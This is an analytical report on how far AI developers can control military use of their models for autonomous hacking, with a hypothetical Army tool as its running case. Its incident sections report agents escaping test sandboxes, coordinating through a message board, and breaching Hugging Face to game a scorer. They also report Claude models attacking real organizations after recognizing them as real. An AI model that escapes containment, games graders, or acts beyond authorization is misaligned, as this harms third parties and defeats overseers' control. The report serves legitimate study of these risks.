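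Refusals are also a weak barrier once a customer has the model's parameters, because anyone with some technical skill can then train the model further until it stops refusing.

A classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it recognizes as forbidden. The developer can improve it without retraining the model. But it has to run between the user and the model, so whoever operates the server decides whether it stays on.

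Classifiers can work well. In one case from the September report, they blocked dangerous biology requests so consistently that a researcher planning bird flu experiments could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models. Hacking is harder to block because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that frontier models were refusing a lot of legitimate security work. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened safeguards for customers they have vetted.

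### Access tiers for models with strong hacking ability

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to the general public, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to organizations Anthropic has approved. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards, rather than limits in the model's ability, to keep Fable's users from hacking with it.

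Commercial AI models have considerable hacking skill. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage operations on which GPT-5.2 Codex had scored zero. OpenAI's specialized GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent. The two companies' scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers. OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak, with two.

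| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analyzing malware, confirming weaknesses |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized test attacks, and developing offensive tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
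| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals from some general models but not from GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized test attacks, with fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval. |

The Army could use these programs for some purposes, because Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. The team has to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. ARCYBER could confirm this for an Army network but not for an adversary's. Every tier also forbids denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices.

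A contractor would also need separate permission to serve the Army, because Anthropic's standard approval covers only work on a customer's own systems. A security firm can apply to run Claude itself and hand over finished results, or to sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model. But Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers instruct the model, which would probably include a tool that soldiers direct. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or embed it in products for others. ECHOTRIBBLE's supplier therefore has no obvious way into either program and would need a special agreement.

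Anthropic also wrote in an October version of its program page that it takes "a more cautious approach" to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose what the model can do. OpenAI seems to treat government applicants much like other customers. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported in April that these applicants went through the same vetting as companies.

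Vetting happens before the customer uses the model, so it depends on an honest application and on what the company can verify. It may also be a poor check on the US government, which helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. The government had even more say earlier in 2026, when export controls made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable for a time and Anthropic restored it to a group of US organizations only after the government approved.

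The tiers also don't cover a good deal of useful capability. All the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit distillation. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) points out that governments did not need the strongest models to expand their surveillance considerably. A contractor might not need Mythos either, at least for writing code.

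### What monitoring caught and what it missed

Monitoring means looking for patterns in what customers have already done. A classifier may not flag any single request, while an investigator who reads a month of them can see an attack taking shape. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this requires keeping data for a meaningful period, because the most sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts. The company therefore keeps requests to its strongest models, and the models' replies, for at least 30 days by default.

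Buying access through a cloud reseller does not by itself prevent this. According to Anthropic, the 30-day rule also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Members of the verification program who use Google's agent platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet let Anthropic's staff review automated warnings, so only customers exempt from data retention can use the program there.

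The September report is the best public test of how well monitoring works. It describes operations from December 2025 to August 2026 by suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware companies and others. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic also found six cases in China, Russia and Yemen of weapons work or of weapons-related intelligence gathering and purchasing. It found these even though the users were hiding what they were doing, so it clearly can recognize some military work from its own records.

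Anthropic often acted late. The Russian group had already stolen mail from at least eight organizations and taken more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. A group in Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had also built simulation software that worked offline without Claude.

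Some users were hard to identify. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties spent a month using only access keys stolen from customers, so the hacker's activity was mixed in with theirs. Dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service reached Claude through a platform that hid their location. The platform also used a service that kept no record of the platform's content. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days.

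Bans also didn't disable software that was already finished. One customer used Claude to help design a surveillance platform that could assemble a file on any phone number. The platform ran on its owner's computers with a local model, so closing the account ended the engineering help but left the platform working. A Russian team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, with a small onboard language model that would decide when to attack. A supplier could build ECHOTRIBBLE in much the same way, using a frontier model to help write a tool that then runs on a small model.

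These cases are the most notable of those Anthropic found, so they don't show what share of misuse it detects. An Army contractor would probably also pose a different problem from the one these cases suggest. It wouldn't need stolen keys or a false location, because it could apply under its own name and ask for privacy terms that other large customers get.

Anthropic's new system for such customers would make military misuse even harder to detect. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which the company planned to introduce in phases from the fall of 2026, the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Automated systems look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, and send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to see them. This makes sense for a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but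 it would not help much if a military customer's commanders had ordered the hacking.

### Classified networks

Some government customers also get different models. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of custom models for national security customers, and said they refused less often when working with classified information. It has not published how they respond to hacking requests. But the usage policy for Pentagon platforms allowed offensive cyber operations, so a version that always refused such work would have conflicted with the agreement.

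Anthropic has described its lack of control over these models in unusual detail because the Pentagon accused it of being able to sabotage them. In March 2026 Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business, told a court that Anthropic "does not have the access required to disable the technology" (quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). In its April brief to the D.C. Circuit, the company went further and argued that it has no access once the Defense Department deploys the model and cannot control how the military uses it (reported in Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026).

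Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, since a company with no control over a model is less of a threat to the people using it. The argument is still probably true, since the government would hardly have shifted its case to future versions of Claude if it could show that Anthropic had access to the existing ones.

OpenAI says it has kept more control. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company runs its own safeguards on the cloud system the Pentagon uses, including classifiers it can update, and is not providing models without safety training. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon respects its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

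If the system works as described, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could. But a classifier reads text, and an instruction to disable a server may not reveal whose server it is or whether an officer approved the strike. Even if OpenAI recognized an offensive hacking mission, it might have no right to object, because the agreement allows all lawful purposes.

A contract audit could catch some of what classifiers miss. The company would need logs that connect the model's output to what happened on the target network, and inspectors with security clearances to read them. The Pentagon would have to agree to both. Any audit rights may be among the contract terms that remain secret. ECHOTRIBBLE would still be hard to audit, because its agents may leave few records.

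### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Press reports in February 2026 said that US forces had used Claude through Palantir's software in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports did not establish what Claude was used for.

US officials and Anthropic disagree about what the company knew. The officials said that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir after the raid whether Claude had been involved. Anthropic said it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or raised concerns with partners outside routine technical conversations. If the officials are right, Anthropic had to ask a business partner how its own model had been used. Under either account, there is no sign that Anthropic knew about the raid in advance or could have stopped a use it objected to.

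The war with Iran is a better test of how quickly the military could stop using Claude. The United States began its strikes on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Central Command still used the model in the campaign, as Kane and Chaudhry describe. The military had full control of its own networks and wanted to remove the model, but it gave itself about six months to do so.

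Anthropic did not try to speed this up, and offered to keep its models available for as long as the Pentagon required. Cutting off a military customer during an operation could endanger people, and would also have seemed to prove the Pentagon's point.

The two operations are evidence about what Anthropic could see and how long a withdrawal takes. They don't show what happens when a company tries to stop a forbidden use, because Anthropic says it did not object to either.

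Anthropic's remaining leverage over a classified customer is its control over the next model. The company could refuse to supply it, and the old version would fall behind within months because AI is improving so quickly. Anthropic could also train the new model to refuse more requests, but Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's argument that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, so officials might well notice. Either step would be far too slow to stop a particular mission.

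A company also takes a legal risk if it builds better ways to enforce its rules against the Pentagon, because under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, this gives the Pentagon a stronger reason to exclude it. The company can reduce this risk by giving up either the restrictions or the means to enforce them.

### Which placement leaves the developer in control?

A developer keeps real control only if the model directs the tool from a server that the developer, or a cooperating cloud company, can monitor and shut off. Anthropic was able to ban the Chinese group in 2025 because every decision the group's agents made passed through Anthropic's servers. If the Army ran the same model on a classified server, the developer would have little control beyond the refusals it had trained into the model and its choice of whether to supply the next version, unless it had negotiated something like the arrangement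 OpenAI describes.

If engineers use the model only to write the tool, the AI company can block their requests or close their account while they work, but only if it recognizes what they are building. It can't recall the finished tool. If the model itself runs on the target device, the company has no control over it from the start, so a company that objects has to refuse to hand over the parameters.

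The deployment setup that gives a developer the most control is a poor fit for ECHOTRIBBLE's stealthy work on isolated networks. A company that wanted no part in the program would have its best chance to stay out before delivery, when it decides whether to supply the contractor.

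## Which laws and military rules apply to autonomous hacking tools?

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover hacking tools. ECHOTRIBBLE would still need authorization and a legal review, and its use would have to comply with the law of armed conflict. The public versions of these rules do not require a person to approve each action an agent takes, so the military largely decides how closely to supervise such a tool.

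### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group in advance, such as one formation of tanks, but selecting any tank of a given model is too broad.

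Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive doesn't define. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. The standard doesn't require constant control, and the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the text. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same point about the previous version, from 2012.

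Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. These weapons must also stop, or request input from their operator, if they can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. An agent on an air-gapped network couldn't contact its operator, so it could comply only by stopping.

ECHOTRIBBLE does not have to meet these requirements, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version also exempted cyber weapons, so the exclusion is long-standing policy rather than an oversight.

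Some of the directive's standards come from other documents and may still apply. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in a separate memorandum in 2020. Under these principles, staff must be able to understand and audit an AI system and to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. An agent that rarely transmits and then deletes itself would be hard to audit or switch off. The principles are broad, and the Pentagon may have few people to enforce them. The Pentagon's AI office told congressional auditors that its responsible AI team had filled only 3 of 10 positions, Bot Mutiny reported in October.

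### Was the directive revised in 2026?

A White House memorandum told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. On June 8, Weaver (2026) reported on what appears to be the same order in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. That would put the deadline in early September. No finished revision seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or changed the policy without publishing the result.

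Without the cyber exclusion, ECHOTRIBBLE would have to meet the requirements for human judgment and testing, but it might still not need the three officials' approval. The 2023 text exempts autonomous weapons from that approval if they use only "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", meaning equipment. Disabling a computer could fit this description, depending on how the Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons treats cyber tools.

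### What a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" covers

An AI company that refuses to support "fully autonomous weapons" has not clearly ruled out supporting a hacking agent. Just Security's article on the directive notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and the Pentagon's categories don't include a "fully" autonomous one.

If the company borrows only the Pentagon's definition, whether the tool counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how the Army uses it. An agent ordered to disable one named server would resemble a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it chose its own route. If its orders covered any server of a certain type, it would be autonomous, because a type of target is too broad to count as an operator's selection. The June slides suggest that ECHOTRIBBLE could be autonomous, because they call the other devices on the network "potential targets", though this may only mean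 devices it could use along the way.

If the company adopts the whole directive, including its exclusions, the ban doesn't cover hacking agents. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon comes close to this, because its weapons clause relies on existing law and policy, and the department's best-known policy on such weapons excludes cyber tools. The clause would restrict ECHOTRIBBLE only if some other rule required human control.

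Anthropic's red line covers only "lethal" autonomous warfare, so it leaves out hacking that isn't lethal. A company that wanted to keep its models from being used for autonomous hacking would have to name cyber operations in the contract.

### Who can authorize a military hack?

Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, and its Section 394 lets the defense secretary conduct cyber operations with appropriate authorization. These operations can be secret and can take place where the United States is not fighting. In 2018 Congress confirmed that secret military cyber operations count as "traditional military activities", which exempts them from the stricter rules for covert action. Those rules require the president to approve each program in writing.

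A classified presidential memorandum from the same year, NSPM-13, reportedly let the president delegate many of these decisions to the defense secretary, who could delegate them further. The current process is secret, so the public can't tell how senior an officer would have to be to approve the use of ECHOTRIBBLE. The administration's March 2026 cyber strategy promised to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security's article on autonomous cyber operations cites this promise and recommends that high-risk operations with the most capable agents require executive-level approval and a written risk assessment, much like covert action.

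Congress learns of some operations only afterwards. The defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, or of using an approved cyber capability as a weapon. That deadline could be hard to meet with a tool that reports back as little as possible. If an agent spent weeks on an isolated network waiting for its target, the Army might not learn of the attack within 48 hours.

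These laws don't distinguish between a soldier who types each command and an agent that chooses its own. The same order could authorize either.

### Legal review of new weapons

Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review a new weapon before the military acquires it. The directive repeats this requirement for the weapons it covers. It excludes cyber tools, but that does not exempt them from review, because the requirement comes from general acquisition policy. Congress also assumed that the requirement extends to hacking tools when it passed a 2017 law that makes the Pentagon report every quarter on its legal reviews of cyber capabilities meant for use as weapons.

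The reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether its design causes needless suffering, and whether its effects are indiscriminate by nature. Only the last is likely to matter for ECHOTRIBBLE. A weapon fails that test if its users can't direct it at a specific military target or can't limit its effects as the law requires.

A tool that copies itself can still pass legal review. Stuxnet spread to many thousands of computers but was designed to do physical damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Reviewers could check this limit in advance because Stuxnet's programmers had written the conditions into the code.

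An agent that runs on a language model is much harder to review, because no written list of conditions determines what it will do, so reviewers would have to rely on tests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Biddle, in 2026 agents broke into Australian government computers and uploaded malicious software to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, though nobody had told them to attack anything. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that AI systems had knowingly attacked systems that weren't their intended targets. These cases suggest that ECHOTRIBBLE's reviewers should test what the agent does when nobody has mentioned an attack, but they don't show that it would fail a review, because the agents involved weren't military tools with an approved list of targets.

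Changes to the tool could also require another review. The directive covers the "modification" of a weapon, and the general policy is similar. Replacing the agent's language model could change its behavior more than most software updates, so a system that lets operators choose a model for each mission might need a review for each model.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war, governs how forces fight once a conflict has begun. The United States is not a party to the 1977 treaty that contains the fullest version of the rules on attacks, but it accepts the basic duties as binding. Pentagon policy also tells forces to follow the law's fundamental principles in operations outside armed conflict. Three duties matter most for a hacking tool:

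- **Distinction.** Forces may attack only military targets. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage.
- **Proportionality.** Forces may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **Precaution.** Forces must take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

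These duties fall on people, not software. A commander can use an autonomous tool without breaking them, but must make the necessary judgments before launch or arrange for someone to make them later. The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet with a silent agent, because its operators may not see the problem or be able to reach the agent. They would have to program it to stop when it detects signs of a problem, and rely on it to detect them.

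Lawyers disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats brief disruptions of communications as too minor to qualify. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of cyber law, reports that most of its experts would include an operation that stops a device working if the repair requires replacing physical parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross also includes operations designed to disable a computer, even if they cause no physical damage.

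ARCYBER's definition of "neutralizing" includes disabling a threat "completely or temporarily", so it covers operations on both sides of this dispute. Permanently wrecking a military server would probably count as an attack under any of these views. Freezing it for an hour might not count as one under the American view, in which case the duties of proportionality and precaution would not fully apply. Even then, the Pentagon's manual does not permit operations against civilian systems without a military need.

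### An agent in a water utility's network

According to Bot Mutiny, Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, told Biddle that an agent might hit its target but go through an American water utility on the way and "take that down too". To see how the rules would apply in wartime, suppose the utility is in the enemy's country. ARCYBER orders an agent to disable an air defense server, which is a lawful target, and the agent finds a way in through the utility's network.

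If the agent only copies itself to an office computer at the utility, uses the connection and deletes the copy, it has probably not attacked the utility. The intrusion would still need a military justification, but there is little harm to weigh because no civilian has lost water.

Suppose one of the copies crashes a computer that controls the pumps, and a town has no water for two days. The commander did not aim at the utility, so this is not necessarily a breach of distinction. But before launch, the commander had to consider any civilian harm a reasonable person would have expected. The agent chose the route later, so the commander couldn't have known about this utility, but anyone who releases a tool that finds its own way through foreign networks can expect it to reach civilian ones. Anderson pointed out that many organizations, including critical infrastructure operators, have no security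 specialist on staff, so a small failure could last a long time.

Not knowing the route would therefore be a poor excuse for a commander who had done nothing about the risk. The Army could limit the agent to certain networks, bar it from industrial controllers or set a time after which every copy deletes itself. A commander who omitted such limits when they were feasible could breach the duty of precaution even if the harm turned out to be small.

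The case is hardest when the agent shuts down the pump controller on purpose because the enemy is relaying military commands through it. A civilian machine can become a lawful target because of how it is used, but somebody has to decide whether this one has, and whether the military gain justifies cutting off the water. The officer who approved the strike on the server decided neither question about the pumps. Unless the orders covered such a case, the agent would have chosen a new target by itself.

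If the utility were instead in the United States, as in Anderson's original example, the Army would normally need the owner's consent or some other legal basis to enter its network. Authority to hack a foreign opponent does not give the Army general permission to enter an American company's computers. If the utility were in a neutral country, entering its network could violate that country's sovereignty. An agent that has only addresses and file names may be unable to determine which country the network is in.

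### "Minimal human oversight" and the human in the loop

ECHOTRIBBLE, which the Army has not yet received, "must operate with minimal human oversight". Lt. Gen. Eubank said in October that all of ARCYBER's work with agents had a human in the loop. He was describing agents in use "right now", so his statement doesn't contradict the requirement.

His "human in the loop" also involves less oversight than the phrase suggests. Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent would do about three months of human work between check-ins. People may still approve the important steps, but daily check-ins don't amount to a person approving every action.

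ARCYBER expects to reduce this supervision. Staff watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board within the command then decides whether an agent may do a given task alone. Task Force Lexington, which the command set up in April, trains the agents in a sandbox, an isolated practice environment, before they work on the Army's network. People check the work and retrain the agents after mistakes. DefenseScoop reported in October that Eubank had told an audience the command was working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He said none of the agents had strayed so far. Outsiders cannot check this, and the agents have had few chances to go badly wrong because their jobs are narrow and people supervise them daily.

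The board's method suits defensive agents on the Army's own network, where people can watch each task and correct errors. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent on an isolated foreign network would get no such trial period, so the board would have to release it before the mission based on sandbox tests. ARCYBER has not said whether the board has any authority over the program. The law is unsettled even for autonomous defense. Brandon Pugh, the Army's top cyber adviser, told AFCEA that agents might one day respond to intruders on their own, but that this raised "different levels of policy and legal questions".

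Task Force Lexington's choice of models is also evidence about whether ECHOTRIBBLE would use Claude. In August, Eubank told DefenseScoop that ARCYBER had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, citing token costs and a lack of AI governance. This is ARCYBER's clearest public statement on the subject, and it makes a commercial model somewhat less likely. But he was talking about agents that ARCYBER builds itself, and an outside company will supply ECHOTRIBBLE.

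### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 20, 2026 to keep drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons until 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). They did not agree to begin negotiating a binding protocol, and they left the question of whether the rules should be binding to the experts drafting them. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026.

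The decision does not restrict ECHOTRIBBLE because it creates no new duties yet. The talks also concern only lethal weapons, and most hacking tools are not lethal. The final text might use a broader definition, but the governments have argued about definitions for over a decade.

Separate UN talks on cybersecurity produced a voluntary norm in 2015 against deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The norm doesn't mention autonomous agents. Just Security's article on cyber operations recommends that governments confirm such norms apply to agents and promise not to use agents against the systems that control nuclear weapons.

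### What Congress has done

Congress has done more to encourage AI in military hacking than to restrict it. In the defense act for fiscal 2023, it required Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officer to plan for rapidly adopting AI in the military's cyber forces. No US statute appears to set specific limits on AI agents in offensive cyber operations.

A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee could change the rules for autonomous hacking tools, depending on its scope. The committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act on June 10, with new rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to track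 failures and near misses. The draft largely supports the use of autonomous weapons. The article mentions no provision on cyber operations.

If the final act kept the directive's exclusion, it would not affect ECHOTRIBBLE. If the act covered hacking agents, the Army would have to change the program's design, because an agent that deletes itself on an isolated computer could not receive an order to stop or easily leave a record for investigators.

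## Who is responsible for harm when a commercial model is used in a cyberweapon?

If ECHOTRIBBLE damaged a system nobody meant it to touch, most of the responsibility would lie with the Army and its contractor, which decide what the tool can do and when to release it. The model developer's share could be small or substantial, depending mainly on whether it approved the use and could have stopped it. All three would struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen the harm, because in 2026 agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organizations during cybersecurity tests, and three experts have warned that the Army's tool could go wrong too.

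### Three warnings about the tool

David Krueger, the professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that, given the "known failure modes" of current AI, it is "incredibly dangerous" to build autonomous systems with a mandate to neutralize threats. He mentioned AI systems that had knowingly attacked the wrong targets, and simulations in which AIs were willing to kill to achieve their goals. The simulations are weaker evidence, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently when people could actually die. The attacks on the wrong targets did happen, and companies have published detailed accounts of several.

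Hyrum Anderson, who worked in cybersecurity at Microsoft and for the US government before running Abundant, warned that the tool might take down a water utility on the way to its target. In his hypothetical example, as Bot Mutiny reports it, an adversary had set up its control servers there. Parts of the example are realistic. Corman (2026) told the House of Representatives in May that water systems are particularly vulnerable to hacking, and that Chinese military hackers had become interested in a sector that few attackers used to target. In August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) described a spree of attacks on American water systems by groups with suspected links to Iran. Adversaries do go after such networks, though this doesn't show that an American agent would follow them in.

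William Marcellino of RAND doubted that current models can recognize a bad idea and worried about poor scaffolding. These are one expert's opinions, but the 2026 accidents provide some evidence on both points.

None of the three experts could examine the tool, because the Army didn't have one yet. ARCYBER has not explained what safeguards it plans, so the design may address their concerns.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

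In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions by leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and then exploiting flaws in that server to reach the internet.

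Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, so the agents guessed that it might hold material about their test. Between July 10 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

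The best independent evidence comes from the evaluation group METR and the safety organization Redwood Research, which analyzed the agents' transcripts. METR (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, 700 of which later attacked Hugging Face. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few percent of the total. But the agents shared what they learned, so after one found a way in, hundreds followed.

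*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had already worked out the secret answers by cheating, but thought the scorer might reject answers they had not earned. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

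Hard tasks made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

People also missed chances to stop the agents. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, including software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood Research did not examine the safeguards.

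### The three organizations that Claude breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to break-ins at three real organizations, the earliest in April. By late July Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organizations, neither of which had noticed anything.

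In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and Claude had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that supplied the test environments. When Claude could not find the text in the intended place, it found real systems.

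| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Suspected that the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was not |
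| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The Mythos 5 case comes closest to Anderson's warning. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude did not know the company existed, but Claude's hidden code stole the company's credentials, and Claude then used them to get further into the company's systems. The package was online for about an hour.

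Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend). That seems fair for Mythos 5, which held a false belief that the prompt had encouraged, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but a careful human tester would have stopped to ask.

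Krueger's word "knowingly" therefore has some support. It also fits the behavior of an agent in the OpenAI tests, which paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead.

These cases fit Marcellino's warning less well, because several of the models recognized a bad idea but failed to act on that knowledge. Mythos 5, for example, wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Marcellino's point about scaffolding is better supported. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

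### How far a test accident predicts a military one

OpenAI calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that influenced one another. Its scale seems to have been unusual. But Anthropic found similar cases of its own, Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehavior across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This kind of behavior is common enough that the Army should expect to see it.

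Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate may not apply to a military agent. Most of those runs may never have given Claude a reason to look beyond the test. A military agent would operate on real networks all the time, so it would have many more chances to attack something it shouldn't. But the Army would presumably test the tool for this problem.

In some ways the tests resemble a military mission more than ordinary commercial use. Both companies had removed safeguards that would have stopped customers from hacking. The Army would have to remove or loosen the same safeguards because it wants the tool to hack. It also could not rely on the hundredfold improvement, which came from a setup designed for the public.

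Anthropic's research model stopped when it identified its target as real. This is the most encouraging result, but it may also be the least useful to the Army, because ECHOTRIBBLE's targets are all supposed to be real. An Army agent would need to distinguish the wrong real computer from the right one, which is harder, especially if a hospital's server and a military server run the same software. It might also be given false information at the start, as Claude was. An intelligence officer who mislabels a network could cause much the same mistake as a prompt that wrongly describes a test.

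A military agent could also face an impossible task, for example if its target had moved or been switched off before it arrived. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. An agent on an isolated network could not ask for help, so it would have to decide for itself when it had tried hard enough and should stop.

Some differences favor the Army. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look, and the company thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A military order can specify networks and forbidden systems in detail. ECHOTRIBBLE might also use a small model, which would be less able to find new flaws and spread, though its judgment would probably be worse. The accidents are good evidence of what could go wrong, and the Army should test for it, but they can't be used to estimate how often the finished tool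 would fail.

### What each party could foresee, control and agree to

Responsibility here means deserving blame and owing a remedy, which may differ from what a court would decide. It helps to ask what each party could foresee, what it could control and what it agreed to. One party's blame need not reduce another's. Even if a reckless commander is fully to blame, that does not excuse a supplier who knew the tool was faulty.

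| Party | Could foresee | Could control | Agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That agents sometimes attack the wrong systems, but rarely the details of a secret mission | The model's training, whether to supply it and, on servers it can monitor, its use | Whatever its contract or license allows |
| Contractor | How its own tool behaves in tests | The scaffolding, the built-in limits and the choice of model | Building a tool mainly for attack |
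| Cloud provider | Little if it only rents out computers, more if it also sells the model | Access to its servers | Usually just general terms of service |
| Commander | Civilian systems near the target, as far as intelligence allows | The orders, the limits and the moment of release | The particular mission |
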